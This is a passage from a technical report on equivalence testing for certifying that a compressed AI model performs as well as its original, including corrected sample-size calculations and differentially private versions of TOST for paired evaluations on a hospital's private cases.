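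The mistake is the 0.84, the normal quantile for a 20% chance of missing a true match. It would be right for a non-inferiority test, which a matching model can fail only by scoring too low by chance. In TOST, a matching model can also fail by scoring too high. With 1,855 items, each kind of failure happens 20% of the time, so a matching model fails 40% of the time. To keep the total at 20%, each side's chance must be 10%, which has a quantile of 1.28. Shieh (2016) states this rule in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, and Lakens also uses it. Singh's appendix on the method explains the 1.645 but doesn't split the chance of missing between the two sides.

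Using 1.28 raises every requirement in Singh's tables by 39%. The last two columns below are original calculations, rounded to the nearest ten, from Singh's median discordance rates.

| Benchmark | Median discordance | Singh's figure, 2-point margin | Corrected, 2-point margin | Corrected, 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 3.4% | 519 | 720 | 320 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 | 460 |
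| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 | 730 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 | 1,330 |
| All 1,707 comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 | 1,140 |

Singh points out that a harder benchmark doesn't necessarily need more items. GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many, because compression changes fewer of its answers. The equivalence margin matters even more, since halving it quadruples the number of items needed.

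The correction also reverses Singh's conclusion that detecting a difference of a given size takes more items than certifying equivalence within a margin of that size. With the right quantile, certifying equivalence takes about 9% more items than detecting a difference, which agrees with Lakens's remark that equivalence tests need slightly larger samples.

At a discordance rate of one in five and a three-point margin, the hospital needs about 1,900 cases, so its 2,600 are enough. If the models truly match, the compressed one has a 92% chance of passing. But compression usually costs some accuracy. The chance falls to 74% if the true loss is one point, 31% if it is two, and 5% if it is three. To give a model with a true loss of one point an 80% chance, the hospital would need about 3,090 cases. (The 0.84 is right for that calculation, because such a model is very unlikely to fail by scoring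 too high.)

The hospital could use the less demanding non-inferiority test, since a more accurate model harms nobody. The upper limit matters more to someone who holds a set of hazardous prompts. If a high score means that a model gives dangerous help, a compressed version that scores well above the original is a problem too.

### What developers report when they claim equivalence

Singh also audited 17 published claims that a compressed model performed as well as its original. The claims came from research papers, model cards (documents developers publish alongside a model) and vendors' documentation. Singh excluded one because the quoted sentence didn't appear in the source.

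None of the remaining 16 sources stated a margin in advance. Ten made the claim only in words, such as "negligible", and six cited a measured result. None released item-by-item results for the tasks in the claim, although three did so for other tasks. Five gave too little information for Singh to judge whether the test was large enough.

For the other eleven, Singh assumed a two-point margin and estimated the discordance rate from similar comparisons. Ten had used enough items. The eleventh, the paper that introduced the quantization method GPTQ, reported 1,838 items, while Singh's formula required 2,010. Singh did not conclude that this was too few, because the formula would require only 1,364 items at the lower quartile of the estimated discordance rates.

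The power correction changes that result because the GPTQ test would need about 2,780 items at the median rate and about 1,890 at the lower quartile, more than it has in either case. The other ten still have enough items at the median rate. A test that is too small doesn't make the claim false, and nobody had asked the GPTQ researchers to meet a two-point margin.

The audit's sixteen sources are too few to describe the whole field. Language models extracted the claims in two separate passes, and Singh alone settled the disagreements. The finding that margins are missing is the most reliable, because Singh searched the full text of every source for them.

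Singh recommends that developers state a margin, run the paired test, report the discordance rate, compare the number of items with the number required, and release item-by-item results. The hospital can follow all but the last, because releasing whether each model got each case right would undo the protection the noise is meant to provide. It would also need to add noise to the discordance rate before reporting it.

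### What the certificate applies to

A certificate applies to one copy of a compressed model. The compression methods GPTQ and AWQ both use a small sample of text to decide how to round a model's weights. Singh compressed four models with each method, using five different samples, and tested them on two benchmarks. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, which method scored higher depended on the sample. In one of these, the two methods' average scores were 0.58 points apart, but the compressed models disagreed on 17.7% of the items. If the developer compresses the approved model again with a new sample, the result is a new candidate and needs a new test.

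The certificate also depends on the scoring rule. Singh scored one set of answers to mathematics problems with two rules from the same software, and got 23.2% with the stricter rule and 56.6% with the other. The stricter rule had rejected correct answers because the model put a dollar sign in front of the number. The 33.4-point gap is eleven times the hospital's margin, so the hospital has to choose one rule before the test and apply it to both models.

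The software that runs a model can also affect its accuracy. When Kübler and colleagues tested a 4-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 17.7%. They suspected a software bug, because the drop was much smaller when they spot-checked the model in a different program. A hospital that changes this software after testing a model is no longer running exactly the system it tested.

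### Failing to find harm

Kübler and colleagues designed their test to detect damage. It uses only the items that exactly one model gets right. If the models are equally accurate, the original should be right on about half of those items. If it is right on many more than half, the compressed model is probably worse. On 20,282 questions, the test detected a loss of only 0.29 points in a version of the larger Llama model. In Lakens's terms, that version is both different from the original and equivalent to it, since it would also pass an equivalence test with a one-point margin. The 90% interval for its loss extends only to about 0.5 points.

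A test like this one suits a developer who wants to find bugs, but a hospital shouldn't approve a model merely because the test finds no damage. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, measured how badly this kind of approval can fail. They studied upgrades that must not harm any slice of the data, such as one language or one group of customers. Each slice has a tolerance, the largest loss the user will accept there.

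One simulation tested a candidate model on 32 slices of 512 items each, with a tolerance of 2 points per slice. The candidate had lost 2.2 points on one slice and gained 8 on each of the others, so a correct rule should have rejected it. A rule that rejected candidates only if some slice showed statistically significant harm released it in 99.7% of trials. A rule that required every slice to pass a non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%.

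The loss was only 0.2 points beyond the tolerance, so it was bound to be hard to detect, but noisy tests can also miss much larger losses. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the true loss is 20 points, the tolerance is 5 and the standard error is 10. This model would be released 56% of the time under the "no detected harm" rule and less than 0.1% of the time under the non-inferiority rule.

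Adding slices makes the first rule worse. With one slice, it released the harmful candidate in 92.7% of trials. With 32 slices, the usual correction for many tests requires stronger evidence of harm from each slice, which makes harm easier to miss.

### Testing every slice

The non-inferiority rule needs no such correction. Zhang and colleagues explain that a harmful candidate exceeds the tolerance for at least one slice and can be released only if it passes the test on that slice. It has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, however many other slices there are.

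Good candidates fail more often as the number of slices grows, because they must pass on every slice. A candidate that had truly improved by one point on every slice passed in 96% of trials with one slice, 69% with eight and 24% with 32.

Suppose the hospital's 2,600 cases cover ten specialties with 260 cases each. At a discordance rate of one in five, the interval for each specialty extends 4.6 points either side of the observed difference. To pass with a three-point tolerance, the compressed model would have to score at least 1.6 points higher than the approved one in every specialty. Even at a discordance rate of 4.8%, a model that truly matches would pass all ten tests only about 3% of the time. The hospital could instead require a three-point margin overall and a ten-point tolerance in each specialty. A model that truly matches would then pass all ten specialty tests about 78% of the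 time, even at a discordance rate of one in five. These tests would catch a severe drop in cardiology but would often miss a loss of five points.

Zhang and colleagues ran into the same shortage of data when they applied their procedure to real models, which were small networks that read handwritten digits. They treated each of the ten digits as a slice with a tolerance of three points. The procedure kept the old model in all ten attempted upgrades, although in seven of them the proposed model scored slightly higher than the old one on a separate set of images.

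Part of the trouble was that the test used Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid for any number of items but ignores how often the models agree. With about 36 images per digit, a new model had to score 38 percentage points higher than the old one to pass. That was impossible for digits where the old model was already right more than 90% of the time.

The hospital would also struggle with this method. On 2,600 cases, Hoeffding's inequality puts the lower limit 4.8 points below the observed difference, so the compressed model would have to score 1.8 points higher than the original to show that it was no more than three points worse. The ordinary paired test instead relies on a normal approximation, which is reasonable with 520 disagreements but rough with ten, as in the earlier trial of 50 cases.

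### Searching for a candidate that passes

A developer can compress a model in many ways and submit whichever version passes. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with 100 candidates, each slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. They tested each one for non-inferiority at the 5% level. In 97.5% of trials, at least one of these harmful models passed and could be released.

They describe three remedies. The first divides the 5% by the number of candidates, so each of the 100 has to pass at the 0.05% level. This cut harmful releases to 3.0%. The second fixes the order of the candidates in advance and stops testing at the first failure. The third lets the developer search freely on separate data, choose one candidate, and test only that one on the reserved items.

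The third remedy suits the hospital best. The developer can compare versions on public medical questions and then submit one for the certificate. If that version fails, the hospital keeps the approved model. Another attempt requires either new cases or a plan for repeated testing that the hospital set in advance.

### Who sets the margin

Regulators set the equivalence margin for generic drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration generally accepts a generic as equivalent when the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two drugs' average levels in the body lies between 80% and 125%. In the sources Singh audited, no regulator has set such a rule for AI models, and recent AI papers that use TOST have chosen their margins in several ways.

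- *Human disagreement.* *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses three points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that.
- *Known gaps between models.* *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses five points, because the gap between its stronger and weaker groups of models is 30 to 48 points.
- *Operating needs.* *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also uses five points, as a strict operating tolerance. One of its systems matched GPT-5.2 at that margin. The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 passed only at seven points, so the paper reports near-parity there and doesn't call it a match.

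*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) could easily have widened that last margin to seven after seeing the result. Instead, it reports the smallest margin that each of its results would have passed and calls these figures exclusion bounds. They show which differences the data rule out, but not that the remaining differences are small enough to ignore.

When researchers have no practical basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that their sample gives them enough power to detect. This may be sensible for a psychology experiment, but it would be a bad rule for a certificate, because an item holder with fewer cases would get a wider margin and developers would have an incentive to seek the smallest test.

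The hospital's clinicians are better placed to choose the margin because they know what harm a wrong answer can do. A three-point drop in accuracy means 78 more wrong answers on 2,600 cases, or about one more in every 33. That may be tolerable if a doctor checks each answer, but far too many if nobody does. The developer can argue for a wider margin but shouldn't make the final decision, since it gains from a pass and patients bear most of the harm from a mistaken one.

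A margin is meaningful only for a particular mix of items. Suppose the compressed model loses four points on the hospital's 2,600 cases, a clear failure. If someone adds 2,600 easy cases that both models get right, the loss halves to two points and the discordance rate also halves. The 90% interval then ends at a loss of 2.7 points, and the same model passes. The hospital should therefore fix both the margin and the mix of cases before the test, and publish them together.

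Zhang and colleagues warn that losses within the tolerance can add up over a series of upgrades if each new model only has to match the one before it. After five upgrades that each lose two points, the hospital would be using a model ten points worse than the one it first approved, even if every upgrade had passed. The hospital can prevent this by comparing every new version with the original.

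## The private equivalence test for means and proportions

If an item holder adds privacy noise to two scores and then runs ordinary TOST on them, the test passes too many systems that don't match. TOST computes its confidence interval from sampling error alone, so the interval is too narrow for scores that also contain privacy noise.

In a hypothetical drug trial with 500 patients in each of two groups, the true rates of stopping treatment early are 40% and 50%. With an equivalence margin of ten percentage points, the groups are exactly at the margin and should pass at most 5% of the time. At ε = 0.1, the privacy noise on the difference has a standard deviation of 4.0 points, compared with 3.1 points for the sampling error. TOST accounts only for the sampling error, and by an original calculation it passes this pair about 14% of the time. At ε = 0.5, the noise falls to 0.8 points and the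 false-pass rate to about 5.5%, so ignoring the noise does little harm.

Noise does far more damage when a test combines many noisy numbers. *Differentially Private Chi-Squared Hypothesis Testing* (Gaboardi, Lim and colleagues, 2016) studied a test of whether counts in 100 categories fit a set of expected proportions. In its simulations the data did fit, so the test should have accepted them 95% of the time. With noise at ε = 0.1 and up to 100,000 records, the ordinary test rejected them in all 10,000 trials. With 1,500 records, its cut-off was 123, but the correct cut-off for the noisy data was 48,231.

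Earlier researchers made this mistake. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hypothesis Tests for Categorical Data* (2015) describes a method that ran noisy tables through standard statistical software, which could not account for the noise. *Adjusting Queries to Statistical Procedures Under Differential Privacy* (2021) calls this "super-naive analysis".

Adding the variance of the noise to the sampling variance and widening the interval to match works well when the noise is small, but Laplace noise produces large errors more often than a normal approximation predicts. In *Canonical Noise Distributions and Private Hypothesis Tests*, Awan and Vadhan (2021) tried a normal approximation with 30 people per group at ε = 0.1, and a test designed to give false alarms 1% of the time gave them about 1.6% of the time. The sampling variance also depends on the true proportions, which the analyst can estimate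 only from noisy results.

### DP-TOST for proportions

Pareek, Molinari and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence Testing Under Privacy Constraints*, solve the problem by simulating both kinds of error. They knew of no earlier private equivalence test for a specific quantity such as a mean or a proportion. Their method, DP-TOST, compares two separate groups of people, so two models that answer the same items need a different version. For proportions it works as follows:

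1. The data holder computes the proportion in each group and adds Laplace noise with scale 1/(nε), where n is the size of the group. Each patient belongs to only one group, so publishing both noisy proportions costs ε in total, not 2ε.
2. For one group, a computer draws a possible sampling error, Z, from a standard normal distribution, and a possible noise value, U, from the same Laplace distribution as the real noise.
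3. It finds the true proportion, π, that would have produced the published proportion, p̂, with those errors: p̂ = π + Z√(π(1 − π)/n) + U.
4. It does the same for the other group with fresh draws, and records the difference between the two solutions.
5. It repeats this 1,000 times. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the differences form a 90% interval, and the groups pass if the interval lies entirely within the margin.

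Suppose a group of 500 patients has a published dropout rate of 41% at ε = 0.5, and the computer draws Z = 1 and U = 0.004. Under these draws, sampling variation raised the rate by one standard error and the noise raised it by 0.4 percentage points, so the true rate would be 38.4%. Squaring the equation to solve it also gives 42.8%, but the computer rejects that solution because it requires Z = −1. If neither solution lies between 0% and 100%, the computer draws again.

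If the other group's published rate is 37%, the interval for the difference runs from about −1.2 to 9.2 points, and the groups pass at a ten-point margin. If the data holder had published the same two rates at ε = 0.1, the interval would run from about −4.2 to 12.2 points, and they would fail.

After the first step, the test uses published numbers rather than the patients' data, so the remaining steps cause no further privacy loss, and anyone can rerun them to check the verdict. Pareek and colleagues released the method in an R package, cTOST.

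*Fiducial Matching* (Romanus, Boulaguiem and Molinari, 2025) uses an earlier form of the matching step. It searches for the true proportions that could have led to the published noisy one. The parametric bootstrap, a common alternative, treats the noisy proportion as the truth and simulates new data from it. This is impossible if the noise has pushed the proportion above 100% or below zero, and it can give the wrong distribution even when the proportion is valid. *Fiducial Matching* simulates individual yes-or-no records, and because counts are whole numbers, each simulation yields a small range of proportions instead of one value. DP-TOST gets a single value by using a normal approximation, which is less reliable in small samples.

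### How well it works for proportions

Pareek and colleagues tested DP-TOST in simulations with a ten-point margin, 200 to 800 people per group and 10,000 repetitions of each setting. The false-pass rate at the margin stayed near or below 5%. With 500 or more people per group, DP-TOST behaved much like ordinary TOST at every privacy budget they tried.

In smaller groups with ε at 0.25 or less, the false-pass rate fell below 5%, mainly because the test rarely passed any product. With 200 people per group at ε = 0.1, for example, the 90% interval is about 37 points wide, too wide to fit between margins 20 points apart. Such a test is safe for patients, but a developer with a good product could not expect to pass it.

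The simulations used reference proportions of 50%, 65% and 80%. They therefore provide little evidence about how the test performs for models that score close to 100%, where the normal approximation is also least accurate.

For a more realistic example, Pareek and colleagues used ACTG175, an HIV trial with 2,139 patients in four treatment groups of 522 to 561 each. They simulated 1,000 trials, using the real trial's dropout rates as the true rates, and compared every pair of treatments with a margin of ten percentage points. The table shows how often each pair passed.

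| True difference in dropout | No privacy | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 92.0% | 41.0% |
| 2 points | 82.8% | 80.9% | 31.5% |
| 6 points (two pairs) | 38.8% and 39.1% | 37.7% and 35.4% | 17.9% and 17.2% |
| 8 points (two pairs) | 15.7% and 15.6% | 14.2% and 14.5% | 8.3% and 8.9% |

At ε = 0.5, the privacy noise barely affects the test. At ε = 0.1, two treatments with identical dropout fail more often than they pass because the interval is too wide. For that pair, the noise on the difference has a standard deviation of 3.7 points and the sampling error is 2.9 points, so the interval extends about 7.6 points on either side of the published difference. The pair can pass only if that difference is within 2.4 points of zero, which happens about 41% of the time, the same rate as in the emulation.

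Pareek and colleagues also counted the runs in which DP-TOST passed a pair that ordinary TOST had failed. This happened in up to 6.3% of runs for one pair at ε = 0.1. Because all six true differences lie within the margin, none of those was a false pass, and the dropout results can't show how often DP-TOST passes treatments that don't match. The evidence on that has to come from the simulations.

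### Graded scores and clamping

A proportion lies between 0% and 100%, but a laboratory measurement or a log-loss may have no fixed limits, so no amount of noise can protect its mean. The usual remedy is clamping, in which the data holder chooses a range from a to b and replaces any value outside it with the nearest endpoint. Changing one record can then change the mean of n records by at most (b − a)/n.

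A narrow range needs less noise but distorts the data more. Suppose clinicians grade a model's answers from 0 to 10, and most grades lie between 7 and 9. Clamping the grades to a range of 6 to 10 cuts the noise by 60%. But if the compressed model scores 0 instead of 8 on 5% of cases, its true mean falls by 0.4 and its clamped mean by only 0.1. Clamping would therefore hide most of the drop that the hospital is testing for. The hospital should choose a range that includes the worst grades, even though this requires more noise.

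DP-TOST clamps its simulated data the same way as the real data, so it can correct for the distortion from clamping if the scores follow a normal curve, but scores with a small cluster of disastrous answers don't follow one.

For means, the test also requires the standard deviation of each group's scores, because the sampling error depends on it. (For a proportion, the standard deviation follows from the proportion itself.) The data holder uses half of ε for the mean and half for the standard deviation, and adds noise to both. The computer then searches numerically for a true mean and standard deviation that would reproduce the published pair.

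In simulations with a standard deviation of 1 and a margin of 0.5, the false-pass rate again stayed under control. A narrow range centered on the mean made a true match more likely to pass. With a lopsided range, differences in one direction passed more easily than differences in the other. At ε = 2 or more, DP-TOST performed similarly to ordinary TOST with 200 people per group, but at ε = 1 or less it was much less likely to pass a true match.

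The HIV trial shows how large that loss can be. Pareek and colleagues compared patients' counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, after about 20 weeks. They clamped the counts to between 100 and 1,500, took logarithms, and set a margin equivalent to a 10% difference. For two treatments with the same mean, ordinary TOST passed the pair in 99.3% of runs, while DP-TOST passed it in 0.9% at ε = 0.5 and 39.8% at ε = 1.

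These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's advice that, for groups of about 500, an ε of about 1 is an effective balance for means. A developer whose product truly matched would fail three times in five. The paper points to high agreement between DP-TOST and ordinary TOST, but agreement is a poor measure here because two tests that rarely pass anything will agree almost all the time. At ε = 1, the two tests agreed in more than 90% of runs for three of the six pairs, and ordinary TOST rarely or never passed those three.

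### Where the power goes

Most of the loss seems to come from the noise on the standard deviation. Changing one record can shift a mean by an amount proportional to 1/n, but it can shift a standard deviation by an amount proportional to 1/√n. In the worst case, every patient's cell count is at one end of the range, and moving one patient to the other end raises the standard deviation from zero to (b − a)/√n. The data holder has to add enough noise to hide that change even if the real data are nothing like the worst case.

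In the HIV trial at ε = 1, the noise added to each group's standard deviation is about 0.33 on the logarithmic scale, nearly as large as the true standard deviations of about 0.35. The published value therefore gives almost no information about how much the cell counts vary, and DP-TOST has to widen its interval to account for this.

We estimate that if the analyst already knew the standard deviations and the noise on the means stayed the same, the matching pair would pass about 90% of the time at ε = 1 and 40% at ε = 0.5.

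The data holder could recover most of this by publishing a noisy average of the squared distances from the middle of the range instead of the standard deviation. One patient can change that average by at most (b − a)²/(4n), and an analyst can calculate the standard deviation from it and the mean. At ε = 1, the typical error in the standard deviation would fall from 0.33 to about 0.014. Pareek and colleagues did not test this variant, so someone would need to check its error rates before a hospital relied on it.

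A better clamping range would also help. *Near-Optimal Private Tests for Simple and MLR Hypotheses* (Chen, Pasupathy and Awan, 2026) proves that, under fairly general conditions, clamping to a fixed range makes a test between two known distributions less efficient, however much data there is. The paper uses a private search to choose the range from the data. The search starts with a wide range, counts the records below the midpoint, adds noise to the count, and uses the noisy count to choose which half to search next. After several rounds, it finds a point near one end of the data. A second search finds a point near the other end. The searches use only a small part of the privacy budget.

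With enough data, the resulting tests are as efficient as the best non-private ones. In a simulation with normally distributed data and at least 200 records, their one-sided test was the most powerful of the private tests they compared. They use a related definition, Gaussian differential privacy, so their ε is not directly comparable with the one here. They don't cover equivalence testing, but TOST consists of two one-sided tests, so their method is a natural starting point for a better private equivalence test for means. It would first have to handle an unknown standard deviation.

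### Flipping the verdict

More simply, an item holder could run the exact test in secret and randomize only the verdict. At ε = 1, it would publish the true verdict with probability e/(1 + e), or about 73%, and the opposite verdict with probability 27%. This method satisfies differential privacy for any test.

It also makes the certificate very weak evidence of a match. A model exactly at the margin passes the secret test 5% of the time, so its chance of a published pass is 0.05 × 0.73 + 0.95 × 0.27, or about 29%. A model that always fails the secret test still gets a certificate 27% of the time. To lower that to 5%, the item holder would need an ε of about 2.9.

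Even if the item holder flips fails less often than passes, the test has little power at ε = 1. If the item holder keeps the false-pass rate at 5%, a model that always passes the secret test can get a published pass only about 12.5% of the time.

Flipping is wasteful because it treats a narrow fail the same as a clear one. Awan and Slavković (2019) point out in *Differentially Private Inference for Binomial Data* that the only requirement for a private verdict is that changing one record changes the chances of a pass and of a fail by at most a factor of e^ε each.

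Suppose the verdict depends on how many cases a model gets right. At ε = 1, five more correct answers can raise the chance of a pass from 5% to 97%, with each answer taking it in turn to 14%, 37%, 77%, 91% and 97%. At ε = 0.1, the same increase takes about 51 more correct answers. The verdict therefore has to be noticeably random only near the threshold, and a model far below it can have almost no chance of passing.

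Awan and Slavković use these limits to derive the most powerful private test of whether a single proportion exceeds a fixed value, for example, whether a model answers more than 85% of cases correctly. The test adds a whole-number version of Laplace noise to the count, plus a random fraction between −½ and ½, a combination they call Tulap noise. Because they know the exact distribution of the noisy count, the false-pass rate is 5% even in small samples.

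An item holder can run both a lower and an upper test on one noisy count, so it could check whether a model's accuracy is within a margin of a fixed target without using more of the privacy budget. This would work for a regulator that sets a target score in advance, but not for the hospital, which wants to compare two models whose true accuracies are both uncertain.

### The Test of Tests

A second general route is to run the test many times on separate parts of the data. Kazan, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *The Test of Tests*, use this idea to make any hypothesis test private:

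1. Divide the records at random into several groups.
2. Run the ordinary test in each group and count how many groups pass.
3. Add Tulap noise to the count.
4. Use Awan and Slavković's test to check whether there are more passes than chance would produce if the null hypothesis were true.

Each record belongs to one group and can change only that group's verdict, so it can change the count by at most one. The method therefore needs no clamping or separate sensitivity calculation.

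The private test needs more records than the ordinary test. At ε = 1, it needs at most five times as many to reach 80% power and at most six times as many to reach 95% power. At ε = 0.1, these limits rise to 44 and 52 times. The limits hold for any test, and tuning the number of groups and the pass threshold can lower them. In one example, an ordinary test needed 20 records and the tuned private version needed 70.

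Kazan and colleagues also compared the Test of Tests with a similar method by Peña and Barrientos, which combines the groups' results less efficiently. For one test at ε = 1, the Test of Tests reached 80% power with 200 records, while the other method needed 280.

A private test designed for proportions needs a much smaller sample than the Test of Tests. Suppose two treatments both have a dropout rate of 33%, the margin is ten percentage points, and a matching pair should have an 80% chance of passing. Ordinary TOST needs about 380 patients per group. Adding noise to each proportion at ε = 1, and correctly accounting for it, raises this to about 390 by this report's own calculation. The upper limit for the Test of Tests is about 1,900 per group.

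For the HIV trial's cell counts, the general method may do better because it doesn't have to publish a standard deviation, even though it makes no use of the shape of the data. With five groups and a lenient 20% threshold for a pass within each, the pair with equal means would pass about 53% of the time at ε = 1, compared with 39.8% for DP-TOST. This is again an original calculation, based on normal approximations.

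The Test of Tests is most useful when nobody has designed a private version of the test an item holder needs. For instance, a hospital might weight its cases by severity and average them within patients in a way that no published private test covers. But Chen and colleagues note that methods of this kind have limited power, and a hospital with a few thousand cases can rarely supply five times as many.

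### One noisy number or two

Before DP-TOST, Awan and Vadhan built a private test for two separate proportions. It adds Tulap noise to the count in each group and calculates the distribution of the noisy difference numerically, so it needs no simulation. In their experiments with 30 people per group, its error rates were more accurate than those of the ordinary normal-approximation test on data without noise.

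Their null hypothesis is the usual one, that the first proportion is at least as large as the second. An equivalence test must instead control its error rate where the two proportions differ by exactly the margin. This is harder because the analyst must allow for every such pair of proportions. DP-TOST does this by matching the two groups separately.

Awan and Vadhan measured how much power their test gives up by comparing it with an idealized test that has a weaker privacy guarantee. They used this benchmark because no private test can be the most powerful in every case for this problem. In simulations, their test had about as much power at a given ε as the idealized test had at ε/√2. The factor of √2 arises because their test adds noise to two counts, while the idealized test adds noise only to their difference.

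DP-TOST also adds noise twice, once to each proportion. If the data holder publishes only the difference between the proportions, one draw of noise is enough, since a patient can affect only one of the groups. The analyst then can't see the separate proportions, but can allow for the largest possible sampling error. For the two HIV treatments with equal dropout, this would raise the pass rate at ε = 0.1 from 41% to about 63%, by this report's own calculation. The public wouldn't see the two dropout rates, which may matter in a drug trial but aren't needed for an equivalence certificate.

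## A private test for two models that answer the same items

DP-TOST compares two separate groups of people. In an AI evaluation, both models answer the same items, so replacing one item can change both scores. Pareek and colleagues leave repeated measurements of the same subjects to future work. The test below and its sample sizes are original to this report.

The hospital could still run DP-TOST on its two scores, but that would waste many of its cases. Each case counts toward both scores, so publishing each at ε would use 2ε of the privacy budget, not ε as in a trial with separate groups. To stay within a total of ε = 1, the hospital would have to publish each score at ε = 0.5, which doubles the noise.

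DP-TOST would also overstate the sampling error. If both models score 85% and disagree on 12% of the cases, the standard error of the difference on 2,600 cases is 0.68 points, but a formula for separate groups gives 0.99. With a two-point margin, the hospital would need about 4,150 cases under DP-TOST to have an 80% chance of passing a model that truly matches, compared with about 2,630 under a test built for paired answers.

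### One noisy difference

The paired test scores each case +1, −1 or 0, as the ordinary one does. Replacing a case that only the compressed model gets right with one that only the approved model gets right changes the sum by two and the mean by 2/n. The hospital therefore adds Laplace noise with scale 2/(nε) to the mean. The variance of that noise is 8/(n²ε²), and the sampling variance is about p/n, where p is the discordance rate. Together they give

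total variance ≈ p/n + 8/(n²ε²).

The compressed model passes if the noisy difference, plus or minus 1.645 times the square root of this variance, lies entirely within the margin. Both one-sided tests use the same noisy number, so the hospital counts the privacy loss ε only once.

The closest precedent is *Differentially Private Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing* (2019), which covers paired measurements such as a patient's readings before and after a drug. Its tests are for difference, not equivalence, but the same sensitivity of 2/n applies to its private paired t-test for values between −1 and 1. The paper proves this figure but uses 1/n in its pseudocode. An implementation that copies the pseudocode will add half the noise needed, so the privacy guarantee for the mean will be 2ε instead of ε.

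### How many items privacy adds

The table shows how many items a two-point margin requires if a model that truly matches is to have an 80% chance of passing.

| | Models disagree on 5% | Models disagree on 12% | Models disagree on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 1,070 | 2,570 | 4,280 |
| ε = 1 | 1,210 | 2,630 | 4,320 |
| ε = 0.5 | 1,520 | 2,810 | 4,440 |
| ε = 0.1 | 4,710 | 5,620 | 6,800 |

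The middle column uses the median discordance rate from Singh's comparisons. At that rate, ε = 1 adds about 60 items, while ε = 0.1 more than doubles the number needed. Privacy increases the number of items by a larger proportion when the models are very alike, because the sampling error shrinks and the noise does not. At ε = 0.1, the number more than quadruples for models that disagree on 5% of items, but rises by only about 60% for models that disagree on 20%.

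Adding items reduces the privacy noise faster than the sampling error, because the noise variance is proportional to 1/n² and the sampling variance to 1/n. At a discordance rate of 12%, the two variances are equal at about 67 items when ε = 1 and at about 6,700 when ε = 0.1.

These figures treat the discordance rate as known and the combined error as normal. The normal approximation is accurate enough at the 5% level. With 5,620 items at ε = 0.1, Laplace noise makes up more than half of the variance, but an exact calculation for normal sampling error plus Laplace noise still gives a false-pass rate of 4.8% and an 82% chance of passing a true match. A stricter test would need exact cut-offs, because when Laplace noise dominates, a test meant to allow 1% false passes allows nearly 2%.

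The hospital's own plan was less demanding, with a three-point margin and an assumed discordance rate of one in five. On its 2,600 cases, a model that truly matches passes about 92% of the time, both without noise and with noise at ε = 1. The chance falls to 84% at ε = 0.25 and to roughly 40% at ε = 0.1. If the hospital tightened the margin to two points, no model could pass at ε = 0.1, even at a discordance rate of 12%, because the interval would extend 2.1 points on either side of the published difference.

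### Learning the discordance rate privately

Underestimating the discordance rate makes the test unsafe. Suppose the hospital assumes 12% and the true rate is 20%. On 2,630 cases with a two-point margin, a model that is exactly two points worse would pass 10% of the time instead of 5%.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that, across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the variance of the paired difference was usually close to a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy of one of the models. As a rule of thumb for planning, this gives a discordance rate of about 13% at 85% accuracy. But most of those pairs were not a model and its compressed copy, and a good copy should disagree with the original less often, so the hospital still has to measure the rate.

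Publishing the exact disagreement rate would let someone check whether a suspected case was on the test. They could submit a fake candidate that differs from the approved model only on that case, and the rate would rise from zero to 1/2,600 if the case was there. *Differentially Private Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing* describes the same problem with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a paired test based on ranks, whose usual form depends on how many pairs differ. One version of an earlier private test assumed that at least 30% of pairs differ, but compressed models usually disagree with their originals on far fewer items.

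An obvious solution is to publish noisy counts of the losses, which are items only the approved model gets right, and the gains, which are items only the compressed model gets right. Gaboardi and colleagues similarly build their tests from noisy category counts. Replacing a loss with a gain changes both counts by one, so each needs Laplace noise with scale 2/ε. The difference between the counts then contains two draws of noise, which raises the number of items needed at ε = 1 from 2,630 to about 2,700.

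The hospital can avoid even that small increase by publishing the difference (gains minus losses) and the total (gains plus losses), each with noise of scale 2/ε. Replacing a loss with a gain changes the difference by two and does not change the total. Replacing a loss with a case on which the models agree changes both by one. The two changes never add up to more than two, so publishing both numbers uses a privacy budget of ε, and the difference contains no more noise than if the hospital had published it alone. Readers can estimate the gains and losses by adding or subtracting the two numbers and halving the result. At ε = 1, the noise on each estimate has a standard deviation of 2.0 cases, compared with 2.8 if the hospital had published the counts directly.

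In the earlier example, the compressed model had 273 losses and 247 gains, so the true difference is −26 and the true total is 520. Suppose the noise at ε = 1 changes these to −23 and 518. The published difference is a loss of 0.9 points, and the estimated discordance rate is 19.9%. The 90% interval runs from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 0.6, so the model passes at a margin of three points.

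The noise on the total has a standard deviation of 2.8 cases at ε = 1 and 28 at ε = 0.1. With 520 disagreements, even an error of 28 cases would change the estimated standard error by less than 3%. With only a few dozen disagreements, the noisy total could be negative, or so close to zero that the interval would be far too narrow. The private t-test in *Differentially Private Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing* does not reject the null hypothesis of no difference if its noisy variance is negative. For an equivalence test, the cautious response is to fail the candidate, or to set a minimum discordance rate before the test and use it whenever the noisy estimate is lower.

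### Publishing the numbers or only the verdict

As in DP-TOST, the hospital computes the verdict using only the noisy numbers and public facts. Changing one case makes each possible pair of noisy numbers at most e^ε times more or less likely, so the same limit applies to the probability of a pass. This property, called post-processing, means that the verdict adds no privacy loss beyond that of the noisy numbers.

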